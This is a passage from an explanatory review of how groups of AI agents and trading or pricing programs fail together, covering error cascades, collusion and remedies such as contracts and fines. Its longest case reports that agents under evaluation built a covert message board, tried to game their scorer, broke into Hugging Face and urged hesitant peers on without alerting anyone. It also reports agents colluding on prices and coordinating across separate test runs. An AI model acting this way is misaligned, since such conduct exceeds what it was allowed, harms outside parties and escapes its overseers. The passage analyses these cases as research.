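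The model's predicted ranking of test conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. A direct regression, which predicted the final effect from the original error without modelling the agents in between, reached only 0.47. The model was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is therefore more useful for identifying fragile teams than for forecasting how badly they will be affected.

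### Correlated mistakes

Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake even if they never communicate. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and distinguish it from conformity bias, where agents persuade each other to accept an error. Monoculture undermines the usual case for having several agents check the same work. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss only 0.1%. If they share the same blind spots, all three may miss the same 10%.

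Anthropic found several signs of such similarity besides 18 of 30 agents choosing the same branch name. When it asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

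Agents do no harm by choosing the same name, but they can overload a shared resource if they all make the same demands on it. When Anthropic's agents flooded their job queue, the system accepted only about one request in 20,500. Anthropic attributes the problem to agents acting alike. Competition could also explain it, because once some agents send constant requests, the others may have to do the same to get any work done. Testing a mixed group of models would help separate the two explanations. It is also unclear whether similarity or competition led the agents in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma to all defect at once.

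### Trusting a liar and ignoring a witness

Anthropic also tested whether agents know whom to believe. In one test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could catch the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

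In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had facts that together showed the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of the models did about as well as chance or worse.

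The groups failed to bring the right facts together in discussion, even though they had them all. Anthropic notes that human groups make the same mistake when people don't mention what only they know, or stop pressing the point once the others seem to agree.

Making agents more sceptical would help in the scout test but worsen the group problem, because members would give even less weight to a fact that only one of them had reported. Making them more trusting would have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent acts on a share *t* of single-source claims, regardless of content. It is right about a share *t* of the true claims and 1 − *t* of the false ones, so if true and false claims are equally common, it is right half the time whatever the value of *t*.

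To do better, an agent has to tell the two situations apart. It could do this by checking whether a surprising claim conflicts with the evidence or only with the majority's opinion. The lying scout contradicted what other scouts reported about the same facts, while in the groups, a member's private information contradicted only the conclusion that the others had reached. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

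Conformity can also make harmful behaviour seem acceptable. Anderson describes an agent in a real cyberattack that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

### When checking is nobody's job

An error can also survive because every agent assumes that safety is another agent's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it among bystanders in emergencies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not message each other.

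One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The other task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers but contain little misinformation, although the most popular articles were mostly false.

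The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored on safety than single agents did. In the first task, the safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In the second, it was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

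Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a team's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another. The gaps also partly reflect the teams' priorities, because teams that missed more sepsis cases usually came closer to their budgets.

To look for diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, reducing it from 24 points to 4. On the news task, they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

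So diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis results but not for the safety gap in general. Even the 84% is not proof of cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended. This could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

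The researchers assigned the teams' structures at random, which makes the comparison more reliable. Having agents review each other's work did not dependably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification did not lead to more testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it helped by making the programmers more cautious.

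### How a false accusation could start a feud

An error cascade stops when there are no new agents left to convince or when somebody disproves the claim, but a retaliation spiral needs only two agents and can go on indefinitely. Correcting the original mistake also does less to stop a spiral. Once the manufacturer's agents learn that the forecast should have been 10,500 units, they have no reason to keep ordering materials for 105,000. But if two feuding agents learn that the first deletion was an accident, they still have the later, deliberate attacks to hold against each other.

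The two processes could also reinforce each other. Suppose an agent falsely accuses agent C of sabotage, and each agent that believes the accusation tells three others, 30% of whom believe it. Each believer then convinces 0.9 others on average, so the accusation would normally die out. But if the believers lock C out and C fights back, other agents see C behaving aggressively, which seems to confirm the accusation. If this raises the acceptance rate to 40%, each believer convinces 1.2 others, and the accusation starts to spread. Each new believer may also punish C and provoke it further.

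None of the experiments described so far tested this whole sequence. Xie and colleagues planted false claims about the work, not about another agent's conduct. Anthropic's scout test included a liar, but the listener had to make decisions, not punish the liar. Agents on the shared server disguised their malicious code as another agent's, but Anthropic does not report whether any of them passed on a false accusation. The closest case is the single incident in *Agents of Chaos* in which another agent put Ash on its list of "arrests".

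Researchers could plant a false accusation with one member of a group of agents that can revoke each other's access. They would count separately how many agents believed the accusation and how many acted on it. In half of the runs, they would prevent the accused agent from retaliating, to find out how much its retaliation helps the accusation spread.

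## Deployed systems: trading programs, bots and agent swarms

In deployed systems, errors arise on their own, and nobody decides in advance which agents will meet. The agents handle real money or real work, often alongside agents that other people built, whereas most laboratory groups consist of copies of one model. But researchers can usually see only what the agents did, not why, and they rarely know what would have happened if the agents had behaved differently.

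### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The collapse began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' account and analyses the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on that day and the three days before.

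| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling E-mini contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price of the futures falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders are down to less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
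| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures soon start to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in other securities take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The futures are almost back to their earlier price |

The fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of its shares. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

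High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, were among the first buyers, but they hold very little for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. When other buyers became scarce, these traders passed the same contracts back and forth. According to regulators' figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of the volume in the worst seconds.

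All this trading raised the volume, which determined how much the fund company's program would try to sell. If 27,000 contracts were 49% of the volume, the total in those seconds was about 55,000. The program's target, 9% of that total, was almost 5,000 contracts, even though high-frequency traders had bought only about 200 net.

The exchange's safeguard paused trading because the next trades would have moved the price too far. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. According to regulators quoted in Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers returned. Each program had been reacting to prices and volumes that other programs had just produced, and the pause interrupted this. But the price might have turned without the pause, and nobody can test whether it would have.

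The pause stopped only the fall in futures prices. Over the next few minutes, the prices of hundreds of shares and funds plunged, some to a penny or less, before they recovered too.

### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to the focus on the fund company. The company's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. But volume is a poor measure of how much the market could absorb, because the same contracts changed hands repeatedly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts.

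The timing of the sale is a better argument against blaming it alone. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, more than twice as fast, while the futures price was recovering. The SEC said in a speech that this pattern had at first made it premature to give the sale a leading role. The effect of the selling evidently depended on how many buyers there were. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

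The role of high-frequency traders in the crash is also disputed. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the 2017 version, they emphasised that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, while the slower market makers did. The two findings are compatible, since a trading rule that does little harm on an ordinary day can make a crisis worse. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further.

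In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. His large sell orders made it look as if more people wanted to sell than did. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the 2010 flash crash.

Apart from spoofing, which is a deliberate attempt to make others misread an intention, there is no evidence that any program misjudged another's motives or punished it. The market shows prices and quantities but not traders' names, so a program could not have identified the source of the heavy selling as a fund company hedging its shares. The fund company's own program made an error about the market rather than about another agent, because its rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. A destructive chain of reactions can therefore happen without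 misattribution, or any beliefs about other agents.

### Petrol stations with pricing software

Pricing software offers a longer record of deployed programs reacting to each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public authority. Automatic pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it.

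The researchers inferred adoption from abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. If at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time, they concluded that the station had adopted the software. Stations that expected higher profits might have been more likely to adopt it, so the researchers also predicted each station's adoption from that of other stations of the same brand. A decision at a brand's headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

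Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. This counts against the idea that the software only predicted demand better, since better predictions would have raised margins there too. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, and the rise began about a year after adoption.

The theory of repeated games can explain this. A station that cuts its price gains customers until its rival responds, so a rival that responds within minutes makes the cut less profitable. But if only one station has the software, it can still profit by undercutting its slower rival, so both need to respond quickly to remove most of the incentive to cut prices. The delay is also consistent with the programs, or the people adjusting them, having to learn to keep prices high.

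Still, Assad and colleagues could only infer punishment. They could not force a real station to cut its price and watch how its rival responded, as Calvano and colleagues could with simulated sellers. Two stations might also have bought the same software and received similar recommendations. And because Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, they probably misclassified some stations.

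### Wikipedia bots that seemed to fight

Researchers can also see retaliation where there is none. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied bots, the programs that volunteers run to correct links, undo vandalism and do other routine work on Wikipedia. It counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010.

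On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over a decade, while the average human editor reverted other people about 3 times. Some pairs of bots undid each other's edits for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues described these exchanges as conflicts that arose even though the bots were meant to help. But bots make far more edits than people do, so one would expect them to revert each other more often even if they rarely disagreed.

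Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated and extended the analysis in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They also examined what the reverts were for, using the bots' edit comments and their own knowledge of how Wikipedia's volunteers manage bots. The overwhelming majority of the reverts were routine upkeep.

Suppose page A redirects to page B, and an editor renames B to C. A bot then changes A so that it redirects straight to C. If another editor later restores the old name, a second bot changes A back. The second bot's edit counts as a revert because it restores an earlier version of A, even though both bots worked correctly. Something similar happened in 2013, when Wikipedia moved the links between its language editions to a central database. A bot removed the old links from a huge number of pages, undoing years of work by other bots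 that was no longer needed.

Geiger and Halfaker did find real conflicts, but they were rare. The two studies show that an observer can make the same mistake as the agent with the missing folder. A log of reverts records who undid what, but an observer also needed the comments and some knowledge of the bots' jobs to tell whether they were fighting.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators had much better access to the agents' reasons in this case. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, and each was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

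On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in a shared system for installing software. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the system as a message board by 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They used login details they had found online and weaknesses in the company's systems to reach parts of its infrastructure and some private data. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

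Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

Agents had built an earlier message board in May, after one of them left a note asking for a missing file. OpenAI erased that board in early July while repairing the shared system, without the people in charge realising what it meant. Agents started a new one within days. This makes the board seem less like a one-off, though the research model had gone through part of its training while the first board existed.

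### A mistake that hundreds of agents shared

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to obtain their flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. The agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

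The mistake spread partly as an error cascade. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer, including the claim that the scorer was strict. The newcomer had a much larger budget and later organised hundreds of others. However, agents could also read the paper and make the same mistake independently, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the board.

The belief was also hard to disprove. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether the answer had passed. Some agents left behind small programs that would send a message to the board when the scorer started. One message showed the beginning of the command that launched the scorer, but this did not establish how the scorer judged answers.

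### Why so many agents joined

Wijk and colleagues studied 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. The share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% soon after one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. In the simple model of how errors spread, each agent convinces a few others, but here a single post could reach every agent on the board, and those agents were similar and had similar problems.

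One agent gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But imitation was not the main motive that agents stated. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour:

| Stated reason (agents could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
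| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These counts may understate the influence of other agents. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. They may have thought the search was worthwhile because hundreds of others were searching. An agent influenced this way would probably still have said that it wanted information about the scorer.

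Other agents could also get a hesitant agent to proceed. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on.

The same deference sometimes prevented harm. One agent thought of emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it because it would manipulate a real person. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone.

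### Cooperation without a future

The agents colluded, but the threat of punishment does not seem to have sustained their cooperation. Agents often helped others when their own runs were about to end. At that point, as in the last round of a repeated game, a purely self-interested agent would have had no reason to help. Agents left notes for their successors, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing.

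The agents helped partly because they thought it would barely hurt their own chances. Those that had already seen their flag thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One that still had a large budget reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrificing itself was rational. This reasoning also resulted from the false belief about the scorer, since an agent with the right flag had a great deal to lose.

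But agents also helped when they saw no benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any that tried to free-ride. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because the models had learned in training to work with other agents and carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. In the pricing experiments, the programs' cooperation depended on punishment. A group that cooperates out of habit or loyalty may be harder to break up, because there is no threat of punishment to remove.

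### Misunderstandings on the message board

Agents on the board sometimes misread each other. One found that somebody had changed shared files despite its request to leave them alone. It concluded that whoever did it was reckless or malicious, and planned to change the files back and post a veto. Wijk and colleagues report that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, but they do not describe a lasting feud. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that blocked a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

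Other misunderstandings ended quickly because agents admitted their mistakes. One agent accidentally posted under another's name, which set off an action nobody wanted, and then told the others on the board what it had done. Agents that triggered false alarms also apologised. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, by contrast, no model told its opponent about an accident. The agents on the board shared a goal, so they lost little by admitting fault and could save the others some trouble.

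After the case of mistaken identity, agents began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. A signature proves that a message came from the holder of a key only if the reader checks it, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents also avoided misunderstandings by announcing what they were about to do. In one team, a shared file disappeared and the only agent responsible for it did not respond. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded a replacement. When the first agent came back, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone. Without the announcement, it might have thought somebody had taken over its job. But an announcement helps only if others have time to answer it. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds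 for a veto on a riskier step and took the silence for consent.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The totals for agents and messages are probably more reliable than the classification of motives, which they did not have time to check carefully.

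There was also no comparison group of agents without a message board. OpenAI later tested a different change and found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The incident caused real damage to another company, but because the agents were being tested with reduced safeguards, their behaviour is a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary products would do the same.

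### The Cooperative AI Foundation's reading

One lesson Anderson draws from this and two other incidents is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member seems safe. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces for other Claude agents, none of which was given the whole task.

Agents built on the same model can also go wrong together, even if none of them had a harmful goal beforehand. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in it, ideally one from a different family. The same reasoning applies to investigations like that of Wijk and colleagues, who had to use one of the models involved.

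He also expects groups that escape control to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit help. He calls the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed. Agents looked for help after getting stuck, but the group kept to the modest aim of passing its evaluation.

Anderson is unsure how strongly the agents influenced each other. Most would have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually willing to join an attack. Researchers could distinguish influence from prior willingness by showing the board to a random half of the agents in a sealed test.

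He also wrote before the outside investigation came out, and some details have changed. He describes the agents' goal as getting answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. He knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to stop the others, but OpenAI reported the same day that some had taken destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

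### Agents with different owners

None of these cases shows deployed agents from different owners retaliating against each other. The trading programs had different owners but reacted to prices and volumes. The petrol stations may have relied on the threat of retaliation, but the evidence is indirect. Wikipedia's bots belonged to different volunteers and seldom fought, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face all ran for OpenAI. In another of Anderson's cases, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, again an unwanted form of cooperation.

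Anthropic gives the most direct hint, writing that its shared-server test was "inspired by a behavior we've observed in real-world deployment". It does not say whose agents were involved, what they did to each other or how the incident ended. The agents may all have worked for the same user.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such feuds are rare. Researchers disagreed about whether Wikipedia's bots were fighting, even though Wikipedia publishes every edit. In a company's private codebase, a revoked permission may look like ordinary maintenance, and each agent's owner may have only that agent's explanation of why it happened.

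## Trials of remedies: forgiveness, communication, contracts and arbitration

Several measures could have ended the quarrel in the shared codebase early. A note from the first agent explaining the deletion would have corrected the second agent's misreading of it. A rule that made the first agent compensate the second would have weakened the incentive to retaliate. Tighter permissions would have limited the spread of damage by stopping either agent from locking the other out. Researchers have tried all these kinds of remedies, but many of the trials used accurate records, so there was nothing to misread.

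### More forgiving agents

Generous and contrite tit for tat soften the response to a mistake. A language model has no such setting for forgiveness, but Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, added a pattern associated with a concept, such as sacrifice, to the internal activity of small open models while they chose a move.

Chojnacki had Gemma-2B, a small Google model, choose its fourth move in a prisoner's dilemma after each of the 64 possible histories of three rounds. Its average probability of defecting was about 55% by default, 22% when he pushed it towards "sacrifice" and 69% when he pushed it away from that concept.

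Only 8 of the 64 histories contained no defection by the opponent, so these can account for at most 12.5 points of the 33-point fall. The altered model must therefore also have become more lenient towards opponents that had defected, a side effect that makes it easier to exploit.

Training that takes the other agent's learning into account aims for more selective cooperation. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its strategy as if its partner's will stay the same, and two such agents tend to end up defecting. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues proposed a different rule, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). If *a* and *b* describe the two agents' strategies and *V* their expected payoffs, A follows the slope of

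*V*ᴬ(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*), where Δ*b* = η × the slope of *V*ᴮ with respect to *b*.

Here Δ*b* is B's next learning step, and η is the size of that step. Because Δ*b* depends on *a*, A accounts for how its own strategy will change what B learns. If A rewards cooperation, B's next step will be towards cooperating. Two LOLA agents learned to play something close to tit for tat.

A 2022 successor no longer required knowledge of the partner's learning rule, but it learned to exploit ordinary learners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche and colleagues, 2025) adapted a later method of this family to language models. It reported that the models achieved higher joint payoffs without becoming easy for greedy opponents to exploit.

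Foerster and colleagues' agents picked their moves at random from learned probabilities, which has an effect somewhat like execution errors, but both agents saw every move correctly. A pair that learned tit for tat this way could still fall into alternating defections if one agent misread a move.

### Explaining accidents

Communication can correct a misreading with very little effort. The agents on Anthropic's shared server reached many of their truces by leaving each other text files. But *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares remedies in games between language models, leaves out communication because it does not change the payoffs.

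An explanation is also hard to believe if a deliberate defector could give the same one. Suppose A defects by mistake, so A earns 5 points and B earns 0. If A sends 3 points with its apology, B ends up with the 3 it expected and A with 2. A deliberate defector who sent 3 points would have earned more by cooperating, so B does not have to work out whether the defection was an accident.

Like contrition, this works only after an execution error. After a perception error, B has to ask before it retaliates.

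The same channel lets sellers fix prices, as in Anthropic's market game. Removing it would make explicit agreements harder, but would also take away the easiest way to clear up an accident. Letting outsiders read the channel is a possible compromise, although agents could still hide signals in ordinary messages or in their prices.

### Showing the code

Agents could also let each other read their programs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described how this can produce cooperation even in a single round, a result known as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 points each. A player who submits anything else faces a defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

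Comparing the programs' text is fragile, since one extra space is enough to end cooperation. A more tolerant program runs the other program to see what it would do. But if both programs do this, they simulate each other endlessly. One solution is for each program to skip the simulation and cooperate in a small share of cases, which eventually ends the chain of simulations.

Open code shows each player the other's strategy, but language models that could read each other's programs still used deception as well as cooperation. A company could also publish a cooperative program and run a different one, so the players need a trusted party or tamper-proof hardware to run the code they have read. Even honest agents could stop cooperating if one side installed a routine update and the text of their programs no longer matched.

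Language models add another difficulty because their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights as well as on their instructions and tools. Another agent could have all of these and still be unable to predict what a model will do.

### How mediators and contracts work

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any player who delegates to it, by a rule that everybody knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, the game becomes:

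| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, delegating earns A at least as much as either other choice, and it earns A more than defecting if B also delegates. A needs to trust the mediator but not B.

A contract leaves the moves to the players and changes what they earn. Suppose A and B agree that anyone who cooperates collects 3 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out:

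| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The contract makes cooperating better for A whatever B does. If B defects by mistake, A still earns its usual 3 points, so it has no reason to ask what B intended.

However, the contract's enforcer may misread a move. If the enforcer misjudges each move with probability *q*, cooperating improves an agent's expected balance of payments by 3 × (1 − 2*q*), while defecting gains it at most 2 points in the game itself. Cooperating is therefore still better as long as *q* is below one sixth. When the enforcer wrongly judges that a cooperator defected, that agent unfairly loses 3 points to the other, but the pair's total is unchanged. In Green and Porter's cartel, by contrast, a false alarm starts a price war that costs every firm money.

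### What CoopEval found

Tewolde and colleagues compared four remedies in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players pay into a pot that grows by half before they share it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

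The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each was instructed to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and they played with the winning proposal.

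The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 means the payoff when everyone defects and 100 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | not measured |
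| Reputation, fuller records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but much less well in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. Contracts had the best average, but almost all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the lead to GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate to the mediator. In a three-player game, there are more chances for at least one player not to delegate.

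The last column comes from a simulation in which the models began with equal shares of the population and those that earned more gained share over 1,000 steps. By the end, mediators did as well as contracts, and repetition did almost as well, because models that handled the remedies badly had lost most of their share. This shows what the population might become if users keep switching to whichever model earns more, but it doesn't apply to an agent that meets GPT-4o before that shift has happened.

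Reputation did little to increase cooperation. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet, and they mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions or strategy in 58% of their explanations. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a reputation system requires everyone to judge other players' disputes correctly. An agent that defects to punish a cheat can look like a cheat itself. The models cooperated even less when they had fuller records, although these should help to distinguish punishers from cheats.

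One side effect of contracts was that payments could be lopsided. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. Contracts also require something that agents can transfer, and a payment cannot restore a deleted file that had no other copy.

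None of these trials included a misread move, so they did not test the calculation about a fallible enforcer. Even in theory, the remedies do not guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four can support it in equilibrium (for reputation, the version with the fuller records), but universal defection remains an equilibrium.

### Fines for sellers that collude

When cooperation harms customers, an outside authority's job is to break it up. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with two firms and two products. In each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could collude by each specialising in a different product.

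GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs in each of three conditions. The first condition had no rules, and the second had a written ban on collusion in the prompt. In the third, a program monitored output and market shares for signs of collusion and followed a public schedule of penalties. The penalties were a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a short suspension as the last resort. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines.

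| Condition | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 71% | 50% |
| Written ban | 69% | 44% |
| Public rules with penalties | 24% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the threat of them was not enough on its own. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines.

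In theory, the penalties work like punishment in a repeated game, except that an authority imposes them instead of a rival. If collusion earns a firm an extra Δπ per round, and the authority detects it with probability *p*, a penalty *S* deters it when *pS* is at least Δπ. With an extra profit of 200 and a 40% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 500.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fines, because firms in the third condition also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover it. Some of the improvement may have come from that advice. The program also checked for specialisation and concentration, the same patterns the researchers used to measure collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to avoid those patterns and keep prices high in another way. The researchers set the thresholds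 to keep false alarms rare, even though this meant missing some early collusion.

### Containing errors within a team

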